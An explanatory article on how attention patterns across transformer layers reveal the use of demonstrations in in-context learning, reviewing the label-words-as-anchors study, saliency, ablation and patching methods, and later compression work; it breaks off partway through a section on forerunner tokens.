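# How attention across transformer layers shows the use of examples in in-context learning

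## What do few-shot prompts and attention patterns consist of?

In-context learning (ICL) is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). For example, a prompt might contain two film reviews, the first labeled "Positive" and the second "Negative", followed by a third with no label. The model continues the text with a label for the third review, usually the right one. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on the model GPT-3, drew wide attention to ICL. The paper uses "few-shot" for prompts with several examples (typically 10 to 100), "one-shot" for prompts with one example, and "zero-shot" for prompts with only an instruction.

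Because the model's weights stay fixed, it can learn from the examples only while it processes the prompt. Most large language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture. In a transformer, only attention heads move information from one place in a text to another. Each head produces a grid of numbers, its attention pattern, which records how much each word draws on each other word. Researchers can therefore extract these patterns layer by layer to check whether the model draws on the examples when it answers, and on which parts of them.

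### The parts of a prompt

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, tested film reviews with a simple template and one example per class. A prompt in that format looks like this:

```
Review: The acting is superb and the ending moved me. Sentiment: Positive
Review: A dull script that never comes to life. Sentiment: Negative
Review: I laughed from the first scene to the last. Sentiment:
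```

Each of the first two lines is a demonstration, an input text plus its label. "Review:" and "Sentiment:" are template words, which recur in every line and carry no information about any particular film. "Positive" and "Negative" are the label tokens. The third review is the test input. Many papers call it the query, which can be confusing because "query" also names a vector in the attention mechanism. The last colon is the final position. The model predicts the next token from there, so all the information it needs for the answer has to reach that colon.

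A token is the unit of text the model processes, usually a common word or part of a rarer one. Labels that split into several tokens complicate the analysis, and researchers mostly avoid them.

With labels such as "Positive", the model could answer correctly without using the demonstrations, because it already knows what the word means. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) therefore also used arbitrary labels, such as foo and bar, and reduced the template to an arrow between sentence and label. Nothing in pretraining links foo to pleasant evenings, so if the model answers foo for a pleasant evening, it got the link from the prompt. Arbitrary labels also separate the class of a text (complaint) from the label that stands for it (bar), which are hard to distinguish when the label names the class.

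Gao and Gao score an answer by its margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. They measure it in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. At a margin of 2 nats, the correct label is about seven times as probable as the wrong one, and at zero the two are equally probable.

### Layers and the residual stream

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a very large one. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each position in the text keeps its own running vector, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and the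 outputs of all the layers so far, and each layer's output stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

A layer has two blocks. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues' survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), with the normalisation steps left out, a layer updates the residual stream x by two additions:

x_mid = x + attention(x)
x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The feed-forward block (also called the MLP) works on each position separately, so at the final colon it can transform only what is already there. The attention block is the only part of the layer that can bring in information from other positions, such as the word "Positive" two lines up. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities.

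Papers differ in where they divide early, middle and late layers. Wang and colleagues count layers 25 to 48 of the 48-layer GPT2-XL, the second half of the model, as deep. Gao and Gao use "middle" for layers 10 to 23 of a 36-layer model, counting from zero, a range that extends well past the midpoint. A claim about "deep layers" therefore means little without the layer numbers and the model's total number of layers.

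### What an attention head computes

An attention block contains several heads, each of which adds its own output to the residual stream independently of the others. Qwen3-4B, one of the models Gao and Gao studied, has 32 heads in each of its 36 layers, or 1,152 in all.

At each position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The head then takes the dot product of one position's query with another position's key. If the two vectors point in similar directions, the dot product is large, which produces a large attention weight. The larger the weight, the more of the second position's value vector is added to the head's output at the first position.

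For a query q, the keys k of the available positions, and key vectors of length d, the weights are

softmax(q·k / √d)

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to one. The division by √d comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. Without this division, dot-product attention did worse than additive attention when the vectors had many dimensions.

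Suppose a head at the final position of the review prompt can attend to only three positions: the label token "Positive", the label token "Negative", and the final position itself. Suppose their scores, already divided by √d, are 2, 0 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 1 and 1, which add up to 9.39. Dividing each by this total gives weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The head multiplies each position's value vector by its weight, adds up the results, multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix, and adds the output to the residual stream at the final position. If the value vector at "Positive" encodes that label, most of what the head adds is information about "Positive".

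Now add a fourth position, the first token of the prompt, with a score of 2.

| Position | Score | e^score | Weight among three | Weight among four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive" | 2 | 7.39 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| "Negative" | 0 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Final position | 0 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| First token | 2 | 7.39 | not present | 0.44 |

The weight on "Positive" has almost halved, although neither "Positive" nor its match with the test input has changed. It is still 7.39 times the weight on "Negative". Attention weights are shares of a fixed total, so one token's weight can fall because another token elsewhere in the prompt now takes part of that total.

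The number of demonstrations matters for the same reason. Gao and Gao write the total attention on matching label tokens as

m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + R + e^S)

where N is the number of label tokens, n the number whose class matches the test input, L the score of a matching one, S the score of the first token and R the contribution of everything else. Non-matching labels have a score of zero. With the numbers from the table (n = 1, N = 2, R = 1) this gives 0.44 again. With twelve demonstrations, six of them matching, and the same scores, m rises to 0.75, while each matching label token gets only about 0.13. So a faint weight on every single label can go together with heavy use of the labels as a group. The formula by itself is only algebra, and how well real heads follow it is an empirical matter.

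An attention head does two things that can vary independently. Its queries and keys determine where it attends, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies from there. The attention pattern shows only where the head attends, which is one of several reasons to be careful about using it as an explanation.

### Attention sinks

The example used the first token because attention often concentrates there. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that heads above the bottom two layers of Llama-2-7B attend heavily to the first token, whatever it is. They called such positions attention sinks. Their explanation is that softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one, so a head that finds no good match must still put its attention somewhere.

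The content of the sink hardly seems to matter. To save memory, Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a book while keeping only the keys and values of the latest 1,024 tokens. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose to 5,158. It was 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens plus the latest 1,020, and 5.60 when they replaced those first four tokens with line breaks. Line breaks carry almost no meaning, so the model must have needed those positions for something else.

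The first token draws this attention partly because it is the only one that every position can attend to, since each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. It is also unusually stable because, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, there are no earlier tokens from which attention could bring it information. This pattern has proved hard to remove. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes an attempt to give a model a dedicated, learnable sink. The new sink took over much of this attention in some heads, but in others the first token continued to receive it, and the developers left the new sink out of their final design.

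In ICL, a large weight on the first token therefore usually reflects attention that a head has not placed elsewhere. Gao and Gao found that even the heads in Qwen3-4B that pick out matching labels most sharply place 0.34 to 0.36 of their attention on the first token. Elhage and colleagues suggest scaling each weight by the length of the value vector at its position, since positions that collect unused attention tend to have small value vectors and contribute little despite their large weights.

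### The causal mask

The causal mask is the rule that a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The model enforces it by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. In a grid with one row per token, an attention pattern therefore fills only the lower-left triangle. One of Gao and Gao's twelve-demonstration prompts has 149 tokens, which still gives 11,175 weights per head and nearly 13 million across the heads of Qwen3-4B. That is too many to read one by one, so every study has to average, select or summarise them.

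Because of the mask, the test input, which comes last, cannot affect the computation at the demonstrations. In the review prompt, the residual stream at "Positive" is the same at every layer whether the third review is positive or negative. Wang and colleagues used this to compute the vectors at the label tokens once, store them, and reuse them for new test inputs. Later positions must read whatever the demonstrations contribute from the demonstrations' own positions, where it was computed independently of the test input. Any comparison between the test input and the demonstrations has to happen at the tokens of the test input or at the template words after it.

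The order within a demonstration matters too. The label "Positive" comes after the first review, so the label token can draw on the whole review, but the review's words cannot draw on the label. The label token is the first position where the model can combine a text with its label, which makes it less surprising that Wang and colleagues found label words acting as "anchors" for information from the demonstrations. The mask allows the model to store information at the label token but does not force it to, and the model could in principle use the template words that follow instead.

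The mask's effect on accuracy can be measured without looking inside the model. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) included each prompt twice, so that tokens in the second copy could attend to the whole of the first. With the models told not to reason step by step, this significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark and significantly worsened none. In the most striking case, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was given a list of 50 names and then asked for the 25th, and repetition raised its accuracy from 21% to 97%. Without repetition, the model processes the names before the request, so its representations of them can't depend on which position is requested. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the extra length alone was not the cause. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and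 Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) uses the same method on tasks that need a label for every token, where accuracy rose with each further repetition.

### Induction heads

The best-known example of heads that store something at one position and read it later is the induction head. Elhage and colleagues described it in 2021 in small transformers with two layers and no feed-forward blocks. Its effect is a simple rule of continuation:

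[A][B] ... [A] → [B]

If token A came right before token B earlier in the text, and A has just appeared again, the head makes B more likely as the next token. For example, after "Marta Quill opened the letter, and then Marta", it makes "Quill" more likely.

Two heads in different layers produce this. The previous-token head, in the earlier layer, attends from each token to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the residual stream at "Quill" also holds the information "came after Marta". The induction head, in the later layer, has a query at the second "Marta" that matches keys carrying "came after Marta", so it attends to "Quill" and copies that token's identity into the prediction. One layer cannot do this, because the induction head depends on what the previous-token head has already written. If there is no earlier match, the induction head attends to the first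 token and has little effect.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, introduced a test for induction heads that works on models of any size. They give a model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of the same sequence. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). Because the tokens are random, the head can't rely on familiar phrases.

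Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. They defined in-context learning more broadly than labelling by example, as a model's general tendency to predict later tokens better than earlier ones, and measured it as the difference in loss between the 500th and the 50th token of a text. In small attention-only models their evidence is causal, because removing the heads greatly reduces this benefit. For large models, they rate their evidence that the heads account for most in-context learning as medium and correlational. These results don't show that induction heads explain how a large model labels a film review.

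The literal rule cannot do that job alone either. At the final position of the review prompt, the current token is the colon after "Sentiment". The same colon came before "Positive" in the first line and "Negative" in the second, so a head that matches on exact tokens can narrow the answer down to the labels but cannot choose between them. To choose, a head would have to match on the kind of review that came before each label. Olsson and colleagues allow for something like this with a "fuzzy" version of the rule, in which the earlier A only has to resemble the current one. Gao and Gao describe the label-reading heads in their models as, in effect, induction heads that match on a class.

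### Weights, gradients and interventions

Evidence about what a head contributes comes in three kinds, and the difference matters every time a paper reports that a token is "important".

Observed attention weights show where a head drew its information from on a given prompt. Gradients estimate how much the result would change if one of those weights changed slightly. In an intervention, researchers change something inside the model and measure the effect on the answer.

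The usual gradient method in this field calculates an attention weight's saliency by multiplying the weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it and taking the absolute value. If a head puts 0.79 of its attention on "Positive", and the loss falls at a rate of 0.5 nats per unit of that weight, the saliency is about 0.40. This is roughly how much the loss would rise, in nats, if the weight dropped to zero. The estimate assumes that the rate stays constant as the weight falls, which may well not be true for a large weight.

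Ablation, the blunter kind of intervention, overwrites a component's output to see what stops working. Zero-ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean-ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean-ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Gao and Gao use mean-ablation and compare each set of heads with random heads from the same layers, since ablating any twenty heads might impair the model somewhat.

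Activation patching is more precise. An activation is any vector that the model computes, such as a head's output or the residual stream at one position. The method needs two prompts that differ in one respect. For the review prompt, one could replace the glowing first review with a hostile one of the same length and leave its label as "Positive". *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the method for non-experts, describes three runs of the model. The researcher first runs the model on each prompt and records its behaviour, then runs the original prompt again but overwrites one activation, say the residual stream at "Positive" in layer 15, with its counterpart from the altered prompt. If the margin drops most of the way to its value on the altered prompt, then most of the effect of changing the review passes through that activation. Whatever the two prompts share, including the template and the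 test input, cancels out of the comparison.

Patching can run in either direction. Putting a corrupted activation into a good run tests whether the model needs the original activation, while putting a good activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If an answer depends on two heads together, corrupting either one damages the answer, but restoring only one does not recover it. If either head is enough on its own, corrupting one may change nothing, and a researcher who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that neither head mattered.

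## What did the first layer-by-layer study of label words find?

In December 2023, at the language-processing conference EMNLP, Wang and colleagues proposed that ICL works in two stages. In the early layers, each label token gathers information from the text before it. In the deep layers, the final position takes that information from the label tokens, and the model uses it to form its answer. The paper calls the label tokens anchors because both stages pass through them.

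Most earlier research had either changed the prompt and recorded how the answers changed, or compared ICL with a known procedure such as gradient descent or Bayesian inference. The anchor hypothesis is more specific because it concerns particular links between tokens in particular layers, which researchers can measure and cut. Wang and colleagues tested the gathering stage with an intervention, but tested the reading stage mainly with a correlation.

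### Models and datasets

Most of the experiments used GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Wang and colleagues repeated the main tests on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They used four classification datasets:

- SST-2: film reviews, positive or negative.
- TREC: questions sorted by the type of answer they call for (abbreviation, entity, description, person, location or number).
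- AGNews: news articles on four topics.
- EmoC: short dialogues labelled happy, sad, angry or "others".

Each prompt had one demonstration per class, for a total of two to six. The study sampled 1,000 test inputs and averaged the results over five random seeds, each with a different set of demonstrations.

GPT2-XL is not very good at these tasks. It scored 61.28% on SST-2, where random guessing would score 50%, and 15.44% on EmoC, where guessing at random among the four labels would score 25%. Its low accuracy is a limited problem because most of the study's measures compare the model's output with its own output under other conditions, not with the correct label. They therefore show how the model arrives at its answers, right or wrong. But a model that often fails to learn from its demonstrations is not ideal for studying how such learning works, so later tests on stronger models are important.

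### Measuring the links between words

Wang and colleagues scored each link by its saliency, the attention weight multiplied by the gradient of the loss. For layer l they calculated

I_l = | Σ_h A_(h,l) ⊙ ∂L/∂A_(h,l) |

Here A_(h,l) is the attention pattern of head h in layer l, L is the loss on the classification task, and ⊙ multiplies two grids entry by entry. The result is one grid per layer, whose entry (i, j) estimates how much the flow of information from token j to token i matters for the answer.

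Suppose a head at the final position puts a weight of 0.30 on "Positive", and the gradient for that weight is −0.5. The saliency is the absolute value of their product, 0.15. The head also puts a weight of 0.60 on the first token of the prompt, but the gradient there is only −0.05, so the saliency is 0.03. "Positive" gets half as much attention as the first token but has five times its saliency.

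The formula adds up the heads' products before it takes the absolute value, so two heads with products of −0.15 and +0.15 would cancel out. Wang and colleagues tried taking the absolute value for each head separately and got similar results.

To follow the links through 48 layers, the study reduced each grid to three averages. Their subscripts stand for ordinary words (w), the label token positions (p) and the final position (q).

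| Average | Links it covers | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|
| S_wp | From earlier tokens to label tokens | High in the early layers, then a shrinking share |
| S_pq | From label tokens to the final position | Low in the early layers, dominant in the deep ones |
| S_ww | All other pairs of tokens | Usually below the other two |

This pattern appeared in all four datasets and in prompts with two demonstrations per class. We would expect it if label tokens first gather information and then pass it on.

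The way the scores are defined makes the pattern in the table less conclusive than it looks. S_wp covers every token before a label, not just the text of its own demonstration, so for the second label in a prompt it also counts links to the first review and the first label. S_ww is also easy to exceed. An SST-2 prompt in the study had about 37 tokens, which makes 666 pairs of a token and an earlier one. S_pq averages two of those pairs, while S_ww averages more than 600, most of which probably have little to do with the answer.

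Part of the change with depth also follows from the architecture. The model takes its answer from the final position alone, and information that a label token gathers in layer 48 can't reach that position because there are no later layers. The gradient for those weights is therefore exactly zero, so S_wp would fall to zero by the last layer in any transformer, whether or not it used label tokens as anchors. The architecture doesn't force S_pq to start low, so its rise is more informative than the fall in S_wp.

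The link from labels to the final position also had high saliency in a newer model and on a different kind of task. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, applied the same formula to LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers. In one task, the model named the capital of a country. In the other, it had to answer 0 for random strings shorter than six characters and 1 for longer ones, a rule it could learn only from the demonstrations. In both tasks, the highest saliency in layer 14 was between the demonstrations' answers and the final position.

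Others have extended the method beyond labelled examples. *Instance-adaptive Zero-shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2024) applies it to prompts that ask a model to reason step by step without demonstrations. In these prompts, information from the question first gathers at the instruction in the shallow layers. *Combining Hierarchical Cognitive Process with Process Supervision for Interpretable Scene Safety Understanding* (2026) adapts the three averages to the labels of intermediate reasoning steps.

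### Cutting label tokens off from the text

To test the gathering stage directly, Wang and colleagues restricted each label token to attending only to itself in either the first five layers or the last five. They did this by zeroing the attention weights from the label token to all earlier tokens. For comparison, they did the same to randomly chosen non-label words.

They measured the damage in two ways. Label loyalty is the share of test inputs that the model gives the same label before and after the cut. Word loyalty compares the five most probable next words before and after. It is the number of words the two lists share, divided by the number of distinct words across both lists. If the lists share three words, they contain seven distinct words in total, so the score is 3/7, or 0.43.

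One AGNews article shows why the study measured both label loyalty and word loyalty. Without isolation, GPT2-XL's five most probable words were "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human". With the label tokens isolated in the first five layers, they were a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A". "World" was still the most probable of the four permitted labels, so label loyalty did not change, but word loyalty fell to zero.

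Isolating the label tokens in the first five layers had a large effect in both GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Isolating them in the last five layers or isolating random words had almost no effect. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of isolated layers, isolating the label tokens in the last layers still made almost no difference. This is causal evidence that the label tokens collect information in the early layers that the model's output depends on.

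Comparing label tokens with random words is more informative than comparing early layers with late ones. Isolating a label token in the last layer cannot change the answer, for the same reason that the gradient there is zero. In the second-to-last layer, a change at the label token has only one more layer in which to reach the final position. Isolating label tokens in late layers therefore has much less opportunity to affect the answer, whatever the model is doing. Random words isolated in the first five layers have as many later layers in which to affect the answer as label tokens do, so they are the fairer control.

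The result also doesn't show what information the label tokens take in so early. The early cut may have disrupted the model's ability to follow the format more than its ability to use the examples' classes, such as whether a review was positive or negative. In the AGNews example, the isolated model seems to have stopped predicting the right kind of word, but it still ranked the same topic first among the four. Later patching also supports this explanation. Gao and Gao found that layers 0 to 6 of the 28 in Llama-3.2-3B carry almost none of the information about a demonstration's class to its label token, and that the middle layers carry most of it. The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the two tests used different models and nobody seems to have run both on the same one.

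A narrower cut in a newer model reduced accuracy less. In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, on six datasets with four demonstrations per prompt. They cut only the link to each label from the token just before it, such as the colon in "Sentiment:". Accuracy was 68.55% without the cut and fell by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points with it, depending on how many layers the cut covered. Cutting the same number of random links lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The link therefore matters, but the model keeps most of its accuracy without it. This is compatible with the larger drop that Wang and colleagues found, because they had cut the label tokens off from everything before them.

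### Attention to labels and the model's answer

For the reading stage, Wang and colleagues tested whether the attention from the final position to each label token predicts which label the model will give. They added up the attention weights of all the heads in a layer and measured how well the totals predicted the model's label using AUC-ROC, a standard score for classifiers.

AUC-ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose the model answers "Positive" for two reviews, with weights of 0.30 and 0.12 on the label token "Positive". For two other reviews it answers "Negative", with weights of 0.20 and 0.05 on "Positive". Pairing each "Positive" answer with each "Negative" one gives four pairs. The "Positive" answer has the higher weight in every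 pair except 0.12 against 0.20, so the AUC-ROC is 3/4, or 0.75.

AUC-ROC suits the problem because it depends only on the order of the attention weights. A head's effect also depends on the length of the vectors it copies, so the raw weights can be off by a constant factor, but this doesn't affect their order. AUC-ROC also works well when a model predicts one label much more often than another, as GPT2-XL does.

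In the deep layers of both models, the AUC-ROC came close to 0.8. In four out of five comparisons, then, the label that the model chose had drawn more attention than it did when the model chose something else. To show where this builds up, Wang and colleagues also calculated a cumulative share:

R_l = Σ_(i≤l) (AUC_i − 0.5) / Σ_(all i) (AUC_i − 0.5)

Suppose the four layers of a model score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, which exceed chance by 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. R would be 17% after two layers (0.1/0.6) and 50% after three (0.3/0.6). In GPT2-XL and GPT-J, R stayed near zero through the shallow layers and rose mostly in the middle and later ones.

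Wang and colleagues describe R_l as the contribution of the first l layers to the prediction, but it is a sum of correlations. If ten layers attend to the label that the model is about to give, each one raises R_l, even if the model would give the same answer without nine of them. The attention could also be a result of the answer instead of its cause. GPT2-XL learned in pretraining what a positive review sounds like, so by layer 40 the final position may already hold something close to "Positive", and its query vector may match the key of the token "Positive" because the two are alike.

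A further test weakens this objection somewhat. It replaced the SST-2 labels with the arbitrary labels "A" and "B". GPT2-XL and GPT-J did little better than chance on this task, so the test used the larger LLaMA-33B with eight demonstrations per class, which reached 83.0% accuracy. As with ordinary labels, isolating the label tokens did the most damage in the early layers, and attention to the labels tracked the answer best in the deep layers. Pretrained knowledge of the word "Positive" cannot explain these results. However, the middle layers may still determine the answer "A", with attention heads in later layers merely reflecting it.

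Cutting the link itself gives better evidence. Cho and colleagues removed all attention from the final position to the label tokens in Llama 3 8B, working up from the bottom layer.

| Layers cut | Change in accuracy (points) | Random cuts of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | −5.14 | +0.03 |
| First half | −10.03 | −0.08 |
| First three quarters | −11.36 | 0.00 |
| All | −10.22 | −0.06 |

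The final position therefore uses information from the label tokens. But the model loses 17.90 points without any demonstrations, so even cutting this connection in every layer removes less than 60% of the demonstrations' benefit. The rest must reach the final position by other routes. The table also shows that cutting the connection in only the first half of the layers did nearly as much damage as cutting it in all of them, which fits poorly with the idea that the final position draws on the label tokens only in deep layers.

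The anchor hypothesis also doesn't describe what the model does with the test input before it uses the labels. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, studied prompts in which all the demonstrations had the same, wrong label. Some late heads in Pythia-1B promoted that label, as the reading stage would predict. But the middle layers had first encoded the correct answer, which the anchor hypothesis gives no reason to expect, and the upper layers then overrode it.

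### Re-weighting the label tokens

Wang and colleagues also tried to apply the hypothesis, reasoning that methods based on it should work if it is right. They started from a similarity between attention and logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier.

Let q be the query vector at the final position and k_i the key vector at label i. The attention weight on label i is proportional to e raised to q·k_i/√d. If one divides the weight on label i by the weight on a reference label C and takes the logarithm, everything the two have in common cancels:

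log(A_i / A_C) = q·(k_i − k_C) / √d

Logistic regression has the same form, with the query as the input and the difference between the keys as the coefficients. It normally also has an intercept, a constant that makes one class more likely whatever the input. They added one:

log(A_i / A_C) = β_i + q·(k_i − k_C) / √d

This is the same as multiplying the attention weight on label i by e^β_i. A β of 0.7 roughly doubles it. Each class has its own β in every head of every layer. GPT2-XL has 1,200 heads, so a task with two classes has 2,400 of these values. Wang and colleagues fitted them by gradient descent on four extra labelled examples per class and left the rest of the model unchanged.

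| Accuracy of GPT2-XL (%) | SST-2 | TREC | AGNews | EmoC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration per class | 61.28 | 57.56 | 73.32 | 15.44 | 51.90 |
| Five demonstrations per class | 64.75 | 60.40 | 52.52 | 9.80 | 46.87 |
| One per class, re-weighted | 90.07 | 60.92 | 81.94 | 41.64 | 68.64 |

In the middle row, the model receives the extra examples as ordinary demonstrations. AGNews articles are long, so only three per class fitted in the prompt. Average accuracy fell, which makes the gain from re-weighting look even larger.

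The gain shows that the weights on the label tokens strongly affect the answer. It is better evidence of this than the AUC-ROC scores because it comes from intervening on the reading stage. It doesn't show that the untouched model relies on those weights to the same degree. The comparison is also between a method that trains on labelled examples and one that only reads them. A fairer baseline would have trained a similar number of values elsewhere in the model.

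Some of the improvement may come from correcting a model's bias towards certain labels regardless of the text. Within any one head, an intercept shifts the balance between two labels by the same amount for every test input, which could offset such a bias. GPT2-XL seems to have had this bias on EmoC, where it scored well below chance before the correction and gained 26 points with it.

### Which classes the model confuses

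If attention to the label tokens decides the answer, the model should often confuse two labels with similar key vectors, because they should receive similar amounts of attention. Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT2-XL on the 500 TREC test questions, using one demonstration for each of the six classes.

Differences between keys matter only in directions along which the queries vary. So the researchers found the ten directions in which the query vectors at the final position varied most and projected the keys onto them, giving more weight to directions with more variation. They predicted how much the model would confuse two classes from the distance between the classes' projected keys, divided by the largest such distance. A value near zero means that the model should have trouble telling the two classes apart. To measure the actual confusion, they took all the questions from each pair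 of classes and again used AUC-ROC to calculate how well the model's probabilities separated the two.

The prediction correctly identified description and entity as the pair the model confused most. It also did reasonably well on two other pairs that the model often confused, entity and abbreviation, and description and abbreviation. Changing the number of directions between 5 and 200 made little difference.

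This test is more demanding than it may appear because the calculation does not use the model's answers. But it covers only 15 pairs of classes in one dataset and one model, and the comparison consists of two heatmaps side by side. Similar keys could also result from the confusion rather than cause it. If GPT2-XL cannot tell a question about an entity from a question about a description, its representations of both will be similar everywhere, including at the label tokens.

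### Replacing demonstrations with stored states

The remaining application relies on the causal mask, which makes the vectors at the label tokens reusable for new test inputs. If these vectors contain the information the model uses from the demonstrations, the rest of the demonstrations should be unnecessary. Wang and colleagues stored each label token's vector at every layer and placed these vectors before each new test input, layer by layer, instead of the full demonstrations.

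This failed with the label tokens alone. The model ranked common words such as "the" as more likely than any of the labels, much as it had in the AGNews example. Wang and colleagues suspected that it lacked information about what kind of answer to give, so they also kept the vectors of the template words, such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". They compared this version with two alternatives. The first supplied the template and the labels as plain text, without the reviews. The second kept the template vectors but replaced the label vectors with those of random words. For the second, they drew 20 sets of random words and reported the one with the highest label loyalty.

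| What the model received | GPT2-XL accuracy (%) | GPT2-XL label loyalty (%) | GPT-J accuracy (%) | GPT-J label loyalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstrations | 51.90 | 100.00 | 56.82 | 100.00 |
| Template and labels as text | 38.77 | 51.05 | 40.83 | 53.45 |
| Template and random-word vectors | 39.96 | 48.96 | 31.51 | 49.03 |
| The same, best of 20 random sets | 41.72 | 57.52 | 52.34 | 71.10 |
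| Template and label vectors | 45.04 | 79.47 | 55.59 | 89.06 |

The stored label vectors did much better than the plain text of the same labels, so they must contain something from the reviews that the words "Positive" and "Negative" alone do not. They also did better than random words, though in GPT-J the best random set came within 3.3 points. Vectors at other tokens evidently hold much useful information too.

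Accuracy fell by 1.2 points in GPT-J and by 6.9 in GPT2-XL, a noticeable loss for a model that starts at 51.90%. The method also needs the template words, so label tokens only partly explain why it works. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the vectors of template words and punctuation have the greatest direct effect on accuracy.

The method made the models between 1.1 and 2.9 times faster, and the speedup grew with the length of the demonstrations. In GPT2-XL, the speedup was 1.1 times for SST-2, where the demonstrations were 18 tokens long, and 2.5 times for AGNews, where they were 151 tokens long.

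### Compression methods that followed

The method works only on prompts made of labelled examples, because most text has no label tokens. In *Anchor-based Large Language Models*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2024) cite the anchor study as their inspiration and this limit as their reason for going further. They trained Llama2-7B on about a billion more tokens of ordinary text, with a stricter attention mask. Each sentence ends in one anchor token, which is either the closing punctuation mark or a new token. The anchor can attend only to its own sentence. All other tokens can attend only to their own sentence and to the anchors of earlier sentences. The model therefore has to store in the anchor any information from its sentence that is needed to process later ones.

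Once a sentence is finished, the program can delete the stored keys and values of everything except its anchor. With five demonstrations in the prompt, this cut storage by up to 99% and made the model up to 3.5 times faster, while accuracy fell by no more than 1.5%. *Anchor Attention, Small Cache* (2024) describes a similar method for code models, which adds an artificial anchor after every line of code and trains the model to gather the context there.

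These results show that a transformer can learn to store information in anchors with little loss, which makes it more believable that pretraining might lead to something similar. But they are weak evidence of how an ordinary model treats its label tokens, because the training forced the information into the anchors. In *SepLLM*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024) offer more direct evidence from a model without extra training. They noticed that Llama-3-8B gives a surprising amount of attention to commas, full stops and line breaks. They then let each token attend only to the first few tokens, the separators and its close neighbours. On a set of school mathematics problems, this cut the store of keys and values by more than half, with comparable accuracy. Separators, like labels, come after the text whose content they would have to hold. But the close neighbours stay visible, so the result doesn't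 prove that the separators hold everything the model needs from a passage.

Compression of long prompts with many demonstrations has since moved away from naturally occurring anchors. *Compressing Many-Shots in In-Context Learning* (2025) introduces MemCom, which uses a separate trained model to compress the demonstrations. On classification tasks with many labels, compressing prompts eightfold with MemCom typically lowered accuracy by less than 10%, while earlier methods could lower it by more than 70%. Like the original anchor method, MemCom supplies compressed information at every layer, whereas those earlier methods pass on only a single summary from the compressor's last layer.

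## What is written into the label tokens before the answer is computed?

Wang and colleagues' cuts showed that label tokens take in something important from the text before them, but not what it was. In the demonstration "Review: A dull script that never comes to life. Sentiment: Negative", the residual stream at "Negative" might hold a summary of the whole review, only its class, or just the fact that a label belongs there. Later studies traced the information through the layers in more detail and revised the anchor hypothesis's account of the route it takes to the label token and how early it arrives.

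### The token before the label

Cho and colleagues started with the forerunner token, their name for the colon just before a demonstration's label. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token at every position, so it already predicts the label at this colon. It does the same at the final position, but with more demonstrations before it.

The experiments mainly used Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, and compared its vectors with those of BGE M3, a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. They used 512 texts from each of six classification datasets, with four demonstrations before each text. If a token's vectors group the texts much as BGE M3's vectors do, that token probably encodes the text well.

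The individual numbers in the two models' vectors have nothing to do with each other, so the study compared neighbourhoods instead. It used kernel alignment, a measure that Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, had used to compare different models. For text i,

KA_i = |N_Llama(i) ∩ N_BGE(i)| / 64

Each N(i) is the set of the 64 other texts whose vectors are closest to text i's vector in one of the models. If 40 texts appear in both sets, the alignment for text i is 40/64, or 0.63. The final score is the average over all the texts. Two unrelated models would score about 64/512, or 0.125.

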